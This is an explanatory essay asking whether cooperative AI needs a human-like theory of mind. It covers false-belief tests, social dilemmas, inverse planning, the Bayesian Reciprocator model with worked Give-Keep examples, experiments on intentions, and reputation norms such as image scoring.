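# Does cooperative AI need a human-like theory of mind?

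## What is theory of mind, and what does the claim say?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do in terms of what they believe, want and intend. For example, someone uses it when they see a colleague pat her pockets at the door and conclude that she thinks she has forgotten her keys. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees also have this ability. They called it a theory because we cannot observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others lets us predict behaviour. Some AI researchers now hold that machines acting among people should have a human-like theory of mind, largely so that they can cooperate.

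The best-known test of theory of mind uses a false belief. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, gave autistic children a puppet play devised by Wimmer and Perner, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, retell the story with a sandwich. Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The child must say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The sandwich is under the couch, but Sally will look on the table because she did not see Anne move it. A child who answers "under the couch" to both questions knows where the sandwich is but has not accounted for what Sally believes. Sally's belief has to be false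 because, if it were true, a child could answer both questions correctly just by knowing where the sandwich is.

Psychologists also classify thoughts by how many levels of mental states they describe. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* calls a thought about the sandwich alone zero-order. "Sally thinks it is on the table" is first-order theory of mind. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is on the table" is second-order, and so is "she thinks that I think it's her turn". Recursive theory of mind means reasoning about what others believe about oneself or about third parties. Children start to pass spoken first-order tests at about four and second-order tests one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*.

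### Social dilemmas and reciprocity

Cooperation is hardest in a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, Alice and Bob each choose whether to give a gift or keep it, without knowing the other's choice. If one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other person gains 3.

| | Bob gives | Bob keeps |
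|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives** | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice −1, Bob 3 |
| **Alice keeps** | Alice 3, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Bob gives, Alice gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Bob keeps, she gets 0 by keeping and loses 1 by giving. Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by keeping. The same is true for Bob, so both keep, and each misses the 2 they would have gained if both had given. These numbers are one case of the general table in Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), in which a cooperator loses *c* so that the other player gains *b*. Two cooperators get *b* − *c* each, and two defectors get 0. When only one cooperates, the defector gets *b* and the cooperator gets −*c*.

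The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that Alice needs to know only her own payoffs to conclude that she should keep. If she and Bob play once, nobody hears of it, and she cares only about her own payoff, she has no reason to give, even if she understands Bob's mind perfectly. Mind-reading can therefore lead her to cooperate only if something else makes Bob's character worth knowing.

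Helping someone can benefit the helper when the two will meet again. Direct reciprocity is helping those who have helped you, and *Human cooperation* (2013), a review article, explains that cooperating today benefits you if it earns your partner's cooperation later. With the numbers above, if Alice gives up 1 to make a gift to Bob now and he makes one to her next week, she ends up 2 ahead. Helping can also benefit the helper when other people find out about it. Indirect reciprocity is helping those who are known to have helped others. It depends on reputation, which is what others believe about someone's disposition to cooperate, from observation or report. Alice may never meet Bob again, but Carol saw her help him and can take that into account when deciding how to treat her.

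Reciprocity does not obviously require a theory of mind. Tit-for-tat, a well-known rule for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A few lines of code can implement it.

### The claim

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues state the case explicitly in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (*PNAS*, June 2025). Most of the paper is about how human cooperation could have evolved. It centres on the Bayesian Reciprocator, a model agent that values another's payoff to the degree it believes the other cooperates in the same way, and the evidence comes from simulated populations. One paragraph near the end of the discussion is about AI. "Ideally", they write, an AI working among people "will have a human-like theory of mind", which would help it to "understand, learn from, and cooperate with people".

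They expect AI systems that make or advise on decisions, in areas from autonomous cars to public policy, to face the same social problems as the agents in their simulations, and they name three. A system would have to recognise cooperative intent, a disposition to benefit others who do likewise, which an observer can only infer from behaviour. It would have to infer people's reputations, both from its own dealings with them and from watching them deal with others. It would also have to reciprocate proportionately, adjusting how much it helps to the evidence about the other's intent. They have in mind machines that interpret cooperation among humans as well as machines that cooperate with humans or with each other.

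People who repeat the claim can mean quite different things by "ideally". The paper's own simulations count against the strongest reading, that cooperation is impossible without theory of mind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents following simple rules reach stable cooperation without modeling anyone's mind when mistakes are rare and games are long.

The simulations do support the claim that theory of mind widens the range of conditions under which cooperation succeeds. When mistakes were more frequent, games shorter, or gifts less valuable relative to what the giver gave up, cooperation took hold under some conditions only if the population included the Bayesian Reciprocator. Beyond those conditions, pure selfishness won even when it was included. Finding a simpler rule that cooperates across the same range would refute the claim.

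An even more modest version of the claim could be that theory of mind is one useful design among several. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for this when they call their model "only one account" of how human-like cooperation could work. This version is hard to disagree with, and for the same reason it gives an engineer little guidance. The reading about range is the one that would justify building theory of mind into a car.

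The Bayesian Reciprocator complicates all three readings because it has two parts, and only the first is theory of mind. It infers what others are like, which a swindler also does, and it gives weight to the payoffs of those who turn out to be like itself.

### Earlier arguments

The idea predates 2025. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme for machines that help people and other machines improve their joint welfare. It listed four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Theory of mind falls under understanding, which the paper divides into understanding of the world, of others' behaviour, of their preferences and of recursive beliefs.

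Knowing another person's preferences can be enough to make cooperation work. Suppose two researchers are choosing what to work on. One strictly prefers a certain problem and would like company. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher does not know what the first prefers, they may end up on different problems, which is worse for both. Once the second researcher knows, both will choose the same problem. They need no promise or contract, because their interests do not conflict.

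Other games require more than understanding. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by hunting a hare. Both may know all the payoffs and still fail to coordinate, and talking helps. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't bind either player, and one way to secure cooperation is a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does. So even on the account that emphasizes understanding, it is only part of what cooperation requires.

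Theory of mind can also do harm. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds to consider, so both keep. Nothing in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so both keep there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But it reaches the first round only if each player can follow the other's reasoning about their own reasoning through as many levels as there are rounds. Players who can follow fewer levels can go on cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues give this as a theoretical example, and add that people in experiments may contribute more to a common pot when they have to decide quickly. They say humans can manage at least seven levels of recursion, but this does not show that reasoning so deeply benefits them.

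Their case for inferring mental states is practical. If an agent knew another's strategy, meaning how the other would respond to every action, that would be enough to find and sustain any feasible cooperation. But most games have far too many possible strategies to search, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and people sometimes have reasons to misrepresent theirs. It therefore often helps agents to look for the causes of behaviour, such as private information, preferences and beliefs. In one of their examples, a self-driving vehicle approaches a fast-walking pedestrian who is looking at a phone, and it helps to know whether the pedestrian is aware of the car.

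Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues had made the point about cars more strongly a few months earlier. In *Knowing me, knowing you* (2020), they argued that machines need theory of mind to operate smoothly in environments that humans built for humans. They give the example of a group of children walking along the pavement to school. A network trained on video can recognise that the children are walking and predict that they will continue, but the children then spot an ice cream van across the road and dart out. Cuzzolin and colleagues argue that no system relying only on past motion could be trustworthy in such surroundings.

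That is surely right about motion, but it doesn't show that a system must represent minds. A system could learn from enough footage that children near ice cream vans run into roads, without representing anyone's wish for ice cream. Cuzzolin and colleagues anticipate this objection. They cite reviews that found models insufficient if they go straight from observation to action, and they point out that pure learning needs a great deal of data. One neural network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned that way would need some 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. A later review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, makes the stronger claim that theory of mind is "essential" for autonomous cars and health care, but the support it gives there is the 2020 article rather than new evidence.

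### What "human-like" could mean

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind to confusion about what having it would mean. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches them through the same computations. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program with a large enough table of stored products can give the same answers as a person with a pencil. That is enough for someone who only wants the answers, but it doesn't show that the program has learned to multiply. They also imagine an engineer who hears that children with a red dot on their forehead reach for their forehead when shown a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but this teaches us nothing about self-recognition.

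"Human-like" could thus mean matching people's performance, computing the way they do, or using the same concepts. In the third sense, a machine might represent beliefs, desires and intentions, the terms in which people explain one another, but compute with them in a way no brain does. This sense probably describes the Bayesian Reciprocator best. It represents what others believe and how much they care about each other's payoffs. It keeps one set of beliefs for each group of players who have seen the same events, rather than nesting models ("she thinks that I think", and so on), because the number of nested models would grow exponentially. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defend this shortcut as efficient, and their argument does not depend on people using it.

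Requiring AI to compute mental states the way people do raises a further problem, because psychologists disagree about how people do it. Hu and colleagues list three main candidates. People may have a theory of how mental states cause actions and use it to infer the mental state behind an action. They may imagine what they would do in the other person's place. Or they may perceive some mental states directly from visible cues. Cuzzolin and colleagues, who want artificial structures that mimic the human mind, lean towards imagining oneself in the other's place.

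A partner sees only what the machine does, so the machine's concepts and computations matter to cooperation mainly because they determine how it behaves in new situations. Matching human performance on familiar cases, such as the Sally and Anne story, is not enough, because a machine could do that with a stored table of answers, which would not help with a story missing from the table.

Specialists have not settled how human-like an AI's theory of mind should be. In their editors' note to *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind for AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether the benefits of theory of mind can survive without the trust, vulnerability and fear of exclusion that shape it in humans. They suggest that engineers should take human biases seriously because these foster trust and save computation. They end by saying that human-like social intelligence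 perhaps should not be the ultimate goal for AI.

### Predicting behaviour without attributing minds

The obvious alternative to theory of mind is behaviour prediction, which means forecasting what others will do without representing why they do it. *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) describes how much an ape could do this way, which is easy to underrate. A chimpanzee that has seen others purse their lips and bristle can form a category of threat displays, expect a charge to follow, and get out of the way, all without supposing that anyone is angry.

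Povinelli and Vonk then turn to experiments that other researchers had read as evidence of mind-reading. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to leave hidden food alone if a dominant one watched it being hidden, and to go for it if the dominant did not. The subordinate may reason that the dominant saw the food and so knows where it is, or it may have learned that a dominant who was present and facing the food usually goes after it. Both accounts predict the same behavior, and Povinelli and Vonk argue that more controls of the same type will never distinguish them, because any visible sign of what someone knows can also serve directly as a sign of what they will do.

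A proposed experiment could distinguish a chimpanzee that attributes sight to others from one that only predicts their behaviour. The chimpanzee first plays with two buckets, one red and one blue. She can't see with the red one over her head, but she can with the blue one. She then wants to beg for food from one of two people wearing the buckets, which she has never seen anyone wear before. If she can only predict behaviour from what she has watched others do, she has no basis for choosing and might as well pick at random. If she can use her own experience to attribute sight to others, she should beg from the person wearing the blue bucket.

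Machines with large stores of data already have many examples of most ordinary situations, so any advantage of theory of mind should show up mainly in rare ones. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, gives this as one of his two main reasons for wanting machines to have it. The other is that theory of mind explains why people act as they do, which a forecast of their path does not. On the first reason, he acknowledges that it is an open question how a theory of mind built from observation could make up for missing observations.

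In a social dilemma, a rare situation can be as ordinary as a mistake. Suppose Bob means to give but keeps by accident, and Alice then keeps as well. If Bob only tallies Alice's choices, he will count one refusal and give up on her. But Alice may be selfish, or she may be cooperative and now believe that Bob is selfish. If she is cooperative, another gift from Bob could repair things. To see this, he has to consider what Alice believes about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that without such recursion an agent cannot tell justified withholding from selfish withholding. A defender of behaviour prediction can answer that Bob only needs a better tally, one that discounts refusals that follow his own. That would work in this game, but somebody would have to write a new rule if there were a third player, a different set of options or a gift that only some of the players saw.

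## How can a machine infer whether someone means to cooperate?

When Alice keeps, Bob sees only that she kept. To work out why, he can ask what people with different aims would have done in her place, and favour the aims that would have led them to keep. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because it reasons from actions back to aims, whereas ordinary planning starts with an aim and looks for actions that will achieve it. It relies on people mostly doing what they believe will serve their aims.

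### From acts to aims

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand, or she may be erratic. Her behavior fits all three explanations, so an observer can't choose between them without some prior idea of what people tend to want.

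Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines that idea with what the observer sees:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each goal it is considering, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which is how probable each goal is given the actions. To find the likelihood, the observer has to plan as if it were the other person, for example by working out which way she would go if she wanted to get to the station. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually take the best route but sometimes don't, so a detour makes a goal less probable without ruling it out.

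To test this idea, researchers showed 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. They said the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals, and stopped the film at various points to ask which one. A wall stood in the middle of the maze, and in some versions it had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall although it could have gone through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for B. When there was no gap, the same path did not make B seem less likely, so people were considering the routes the dot could have taken as well as the one it took.

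The best version of inverse planning allowed the dot to change goals along the way, and its answers correlated 0.97 with people's judgements. A simpler rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, correlated 0.96. The two differed mainly in a few cases where the dot's latest steps were ambiguous and only its earlier path revealed its goal. In those cases, people sometimes rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another, as inverse planning predicted, while the simpler rule rated them about equal. For simple goals, an observer who looks only at the last move will usually do almost as well as inverse planning.

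Social aims are harder to infer from movement because someone can help by pushing, clearing a path or stepping aside, which all look different. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), therefore defined helping by what the helper values. A helper's reward rises with the other person's gains and falls with the helper's own effort. Someone who hinders gives the other person's gains a negative weight.

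Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults 96 clips of a large figure and a small one moving around a maze with a flower and a tree. The adults judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one. The researchers compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far the large figure had just moved and how close it was to the small one. They had fitted the cue model to people's answers. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

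| Aim of the large figure | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues worked slightly better for flowers and trees but much worse for helping and hindering. In many clips where people were sure that the large figure was helping, the cue model gave helping and hindering roughly equal odds. It also generalized poorly. After Ullman and colleagues fitted it to clips without a movable boulder, its correlation with people's judgements of clips with one was only 0.42.

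The cue model is a form of behaviour prediction, so this result slightly favours theory of mind. But the cue model was limited to ten hand-picked cues and 96 clips, and a network trained on much more footage might do far better. The study also measured agreement with people, who may be wrong. In one clip, the large figure pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went off to the tree. People called this helping and the inverse planning model did not, and I don't think either judgement is clearly better. The model rejected helping because the small figure was already so close to the flower that a helper wouldn't have needed to push it.

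People also make these inferences while playing. *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner's summary of his doctoral thesis, describes games in which two players move circles around a grid and score by reaching squares of their own colour. Each can block the other or make room. Players could tell from one ambiguous move whether the other meant to cooperate or compete, and they quickly responded in kind, even when the game changed after every interaction.

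### The Bayesian Reciprocator

In reciprocity, cooperative intent is a disposition to benefit others who do likewise. Helping alone doesn't prove it, because an altruist helps everybody, including swindlers. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, explain why this disposition is hard to detect. Animals can recognise their relatives by fairly reliable signs, such as seeing their young being born or growing up with their siblings. Cooperative intent has no sign as dependable as these, and anyone who hopes to take without giving has a reason to fake it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this is why reciprocity between unrelated animals is so rare, even though in models it is about as stable as helping relatives once cooperators can find each other.

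The Bayesian Reciprocator looks for cooperative intent in the other player's utility function. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, including any weight placed on others' payoffs. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, every player with a utility function follows the same choice rule. The player takes the action with the highest expected utility, and picks at random if there is a tie. Players differ only in what they value. Writing Rᵢ for player i's own payoff and Rⱼ for the payoff of another player j, the three main types are:

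| Type | Utility function |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Uᵢ = Rᵢ |
| Altruist | Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ) |

The Σ means "add up over all the other players". Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ) is the probability i assigns to j having the same utility function as i. If Bob is a reciprocator playing only with Alice, he multiplies her payoff by the probability he assigns to her being a reciprocator too, then adds the result to his own payoff. He therefore values her payoff as much as his own if he is certain that she is a reciprocator, and ignores it if he is certain that she isn't.

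The definition is recursive, since a reciprocator is someone who cares about others to the degree that they are probably reciprocators. This makes the agent's generosity conditional. The formula uses only the payoffs, not labels like "cooperate" or "defect", so Bob can apply it to an unfamiliar game with three players or six options.

To estimate the probability, Bob uses inverse planning, with utility functions in place of goals. After Alice acts, he revises his belief about her by Bayes' rule:

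new Bᵢⱼ(U) ∝ P(aⱼ | U, G, Bⱼᵢ) × old Bᵢⱼ(U)

Here aⱼ is what Alice did and G is the game they were playing. The likelihood is the probability that she would do aⱼ in G if she had utility function U and beliefs Bⱼᵢ about Bob. Players also make action errors, where they do something other than what they intended, and other players see only the act. Because any act could be an error, no single act proves a player's type.

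Bob starts with a prior belief about Alice's type and takes the action with the highest utility. He watches what Alice does, calculates how probable that action was for each type, and revises his belief, which he uses to choose his action in the next game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the prior probability that another player is a reciprocator at one half and divide the rest equally among the other types. They chose this so that reciprocators would start out friendly, and they report that their results do not depend on the exact number.

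### The Give-Keep game

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the update with a turn-taking version of the gift game. As before, a player who gives loses 1 and the other player gains 3, while keeping changes nothing. The numbers below illustrate their picture of this game but do not come from the paper. They are based on a 5% chance that a player does the opposite of what they meant.

Bob is a reciprocator. Before the game he thinks there is a 0.50 chance that Alice is one too, a 0.25 chance that she is selfish and a 0.25 chance that she is an altruist. Suppose Alice moves first and keeps. Bob considers what each type would have meant to do:

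- To a selfish Alice, giving is worth −1 and keeping is worth 0, so she would keep.
- To an altruistic Alice, giving is worth −1 + 3 = 2, so she would give.
- A reciprocating Alice knows nothing about Bob yet and weights his payoff at 0.5. To her, giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so she would give.

A selfish Alice would have kept 95% of the time, while the other types would have kept only by mistake, 5% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 for the selfish type and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for the altruist. Dividing each by their total, 0.275, gives Bob an updated probability of 0.86 that Alice is selfish and 0.09 that she is a reciprocator. Giving is therefore worth −1 + 0.09 × 3 = −0.73 to him, so he keeps.

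Now suppose that Bob moves first. He means to give but keeps by accident, and then Alice keeps. She saw him keep and cannot know that he meant to give. If she is a reciprocator, she will have used the same calculation to put the chance that he is one at 0.09, so she would keep on purpose. A selfish Alice would also keep, but an altruist would have given anyway.

| Alice's type | Prior | Chance of keeping on the first move | Belief if she does | Chance of keeping after Bob kept | Belief if she does |
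|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the second case, Bob learns almost nothing from Alice's refusal about whether she is a reciprocator or selfish, because either type would have refused. He learns mainly that she is not an altruist. His belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.66. Giving is now worth just under 1 to him and keeping is worth 0, so he gives. In this example, his gift exactly cancels the effect of his mistake. Alice's belief that he is a reciprocator returns to 0.50, and she means to give on her next turn.

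In the second case, Alice was justified in keeping, given what she had seen. Bob can recognise this only by allowing for her false belief about him, as the child has to allow for Sally's. If he assumed that she still thought of him as she did at the start, he would conclude, as in the first case, that she was probably selfish, and he would keep too. Alice would then see him refuse a second time and think even worse of him, so one slip would have ended cooperation between two people who both wanted it.

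Bob also interprets giving differently depending on when it happens. If Alice gives on the first move, he thinks she is probably a reciprocator (0.66) and possibly an altruist (0.33). If she gives after he has kept, he thinks she is very probably an altruist (0.86), because a reciprocator would have kept too. He then keeps on his next turn, because he cares only about fellow reciprocators.

This follows from the utility function, and it is why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator". It makes some sense in evolution, where altruists also help the selfish, but it seems a poor way for a machine to treat a kind person. An engineer could fix it by having the utility function also give weight to altruists' payoffs, without changing how the machine infers what people are like.

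### Beliefs about beliefs

To interpret what Alice did, Bob needs to know what she believes about him. That belief depends on how she interpreted his earlier moves, which depends on what she thinks he believed about her, and so on without end.

Researchers usually cut this regress off after a few levels. The lowest-level agent does not learn about others, the next agent models that one, and each further agent models the one below it. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) presents a recursive model in which each player represents what the other values. Ullman and colleagues stopped at the first level in their maze study, so Alice could represent Bob's reasoning about her goals and actions, but not his reasoning about her reasoning about him.

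Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that such cut-offs produce unstable beliefs, and that even a few levels take a lot of computation when there are several players. Alice has to model Bob modelling Carl modelling Alice, and do the same for every other chain of players. It is also unclear whether deeper reasoning helps people cooperate. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) were surprised to find that cooperation favours less sophisticated levels of theory of mind.

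The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids nested models, in which Bob would simulate Alice simulating him, by keeping track of who saw what. To estimate what Alice believes about him, Bob works out what an outside observer would believe after seeing only the events that he and Alice both saw. In the Give-Keep game, both of them saw Bob keep. An observer who saw only that would put the chance that he is a reciprocator at 0.09, so Bob takes that as Alice's belief. He knows he meant to give, but leaves this out because she didn't see it. Alice can use the same shared record to work out what Bob can infer about her, so neither of them needs another level of nesting.

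With more players, Bob needs more sets of beliefs. Suppose he, Alice and Carol all see one game, and then Carol leaves the room while Alice and Bob play another. Bob can use both games to predict how Alice will treat him, but he should use only the first to predict how Carol will, since she knows nothing about the second. So he keeps one set of beliefs for the group of three and another for himself and Alice.

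The number of sets of beliefs a machine must track depends on who sees which interactions. If everybody sees everything, one shared set is enough. If every interaction is private, the number of sets grows only in proportion to the number of players. If some people see some interactions and others see different ones, there may be a separate set for every possible group. With N players, that is up to 2ᴺ groups, or 1,024 for ten players and more than a billion for thirty. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reduce this number by creating a set only when a group has seen something together. Even so, a busy street is much closer to the third case than to the first two.

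The shortcut also depends on people being right about what they have all seen. If Alice gives but Carol thinks she kept, Carol has made an observation error, meaning she misperceived what another agent did. Everyone still assumes they all saw the same thing, so Bob predicts what Carol will do from a record she doesn't share. In the simulations, the agent copes less well with these errors than with action errors.

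### Do people care about intentions?

A machine that worked out people's intentions would be a strange partner for them if they judged one another only by results. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how much people use intentions when they can see them. The 338 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers, and after each round the same pair had a seven in eight chance of playing again. In two groups, the computer had a one in eight chance of reversing a player's choice in any round. One of these groups saw both what their partner had chosen and what had happened, while the other saw only what had happened. A third group played without errors. The table shows how often participants cooperated once they had some experience of the game.

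| Benefit to the partner | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost of cooperating | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 4 times the cost of cooperating | 75% | 59% | 78% |

When players could see intentions, accidents reduced cooperation little or not at all. If a partner's intended move differed from the actual one, players' next move matched the intended move in 82% of cases. A minority still responded to outcomes. When the payoff from cooperating was low, about 15% of players punished partners who had defected by accident. When it was high, about 19% didn't punish partners who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident.

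The computer told some participants in this experiment what their partner had chosen, so the experiment shows how much it helps to know a partner's intention, but not how well people can infer it. Players who couldn't see intentions tended to look further back than the last round before deciding what to do, and Rand and colleagues suggest that they were trying to infer what their partners had meant.

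If Bob knows that Alice defected deliberately, he can rule out an accident, but he still can't tell whether she is disposed to cooperate. She may be selfish, or she may be retaliating for something she thinks he did. To distinguish between the two, he would have to infer what she believed about him.

Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which participants read a story about volunteers who assign children to schools, and had to decide which records to check for violations of the assignment rule. The volunteers might place some children in better schools than they were entitled to. Participants were about 20 percentage points better at checking the right records when the story suggested that volunteers might break the rule on purpose than when it suggested honest mistakes. Cheating and honest mistakes would both put a child in the wrong school, but only cheating shows that a volunteer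 is a bad person to cooperate with.

A machine could also ask people what they mean to do. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players in a similar game with errors announce their intended moves. Most of the messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating paid well and reduced it when cooperating paid less. Asking takes little effort and is often useful, but the machine still has to judge whether the answer is true, which again requires inferring what the other person wants.

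### The list of types

The main limit of the Bayesian Reciprocator is that it needs a list of possible types in advance, and no such list exists for people. Bayes' rule can shift probability among the types on the list, but it can't add a new type. In the simulations, the list contained exactly the types that were taking part. When the agent played against tit-for-tat, it already had a working model of tit-for-tat and only had to find out whether that was its opponent.

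The three types of player in the Give-Keep game don't include a patient swindler. The selfish players never give on purpose, because each player chooses what is best in the current game without planning for later ones. But suppose Alice gives three times to win Bob's trust and then stops. With the numbers used above, each gift divides the odds that she is selfish rather than a reciprocator by 19, and each refusal multiplies them by 19. Her first three refusals therefore cancel her three gifts, which leaves Bob back at 0.50 and still giving. He stops only after her fourth refusal, and she can then move on to someone who hasn't heard about her.

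Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a reciprocator without becoming one, because the evidence is the behaviour itself. This is true only of someone who keeps up the act permanently, since someone who needs a partner's trust for a short time can reciprocate for that long and then stop.

Part of the problem is that Bob treats Alice's type as fixed, so he gives her old gifts as much weight as her recent refusals. The people watching dots in mazes allowed for change. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people the dot's whole path and asked what its goal had been at earlier points. A model that allowed the goal to change correlated 0.95 with their answers, while a model with a single fixed goal correlated only 0.57. If Bob allowed for changes in Alice's type, or at least her plan, he would notice sooner that she had stopped cooperating. He would also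 give up sooner on a real cooperator who slipped twice.

A machine could avoid relying on a short list by estimating, on a continuous scale, how much weight someone gives to another's welfare. People seem to do something like this. Quillien et al. (2023) had 200 Americans watch a partner make two choices that traded the partner's own gain against someone else's, and then predict the partner's other choices. They compared these predictions with those of a statistically optimal observer, and the results supported their view that people are good at estimating the weight from very little evidence. The scale would cover everyone from the selfish to the altruistic. But if Alice is a reciprocator, she has no single place on it, because the weight she gives to Bob depends on what she thinks of him. If Bob recorded only that Alice currently gives him a weight of about zero, he would again confuse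 justified refusal with selfishness.

A machine could also invent types as it goes. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018) developed a method that searches an infinite space of strategies for repeated games and favours those that best explain what a player did. According to the thesis summary, it quickly recovered the right strategy from simulated data and, in records of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, found strategies that nobody had listed beforehand. Each strategy applies to only one game, though, so it lacks the generality that made utility functions attractive. The 2025 paper suggests that an agent could discover new types itself or inherit them from earlier generations, but leaves both to future work.

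## How would it judge the reputation of someone it has never met?

If Bob has never met Alice, he has to judge her by how he has seen her treat other people, or by what others tell him about her. This is difficult because a decent person sometimes refuses to help, and observers don't all see the same things.

### Keeping score

The simplest method is image scoring. Nowak and Sigmund tested it in simulated populations in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). Each round pairs a random donor with a random recipient, who will probably never meet again. The donor can give up *c* to provide the recipient with a larger benefit *b*. The donor's score rises by one point for helping and falls by one for refusing. Each player has a threshold and helps anyone whose score is at least that high.

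In one simulation, 100 players began with scores of zero and random thresholds, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero, so they helped anyone who had helped others at least as often as refusing. They did this without any idea of what other players wanted or believed.

But they did need to know each other's scores. In a simplified version of the game, Nowak and Sigmund proved that cooperation can be stable only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. If a gift costs the donor 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, donors must know the scores of more than a third of the people they meet. This is harder in a large group. When about ten bystanders saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and only 18%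 in groups of 100.

Image scoring is also unfair to people who refuse to help a cheat. Suppose Dave has refused everyone who ever asked him for help. He asks Alice, who knows this and refuses him. Carol sees this and takes a point off Alice's score, just as she would if Alice had turned away somebody kind. If Alice's score is now below Carol's threshold, Carol will refuse to help her, and will lose a point in turn. Alice could have protected her score by helping Dave, so image scoring gives people a reason to help cheats. Nowak and Sigmund themselves noticed that players who punish low scorers lower their own scores.

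### Judging whom the act was directed at

Carol could avoid this mistake by considering Dave's reputation as well as what Alice did. Researchers call a rule for assigning reputations a social norm. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's act. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. The table shows what reputation a donor gets under image scoring and three second-order norms, if reputations can only be good or bad.

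| Norm | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Alice can refuse to help Dave and keep her good reputation under simple standing and stern judging. Under stern judging, she would lose it if she helped him.

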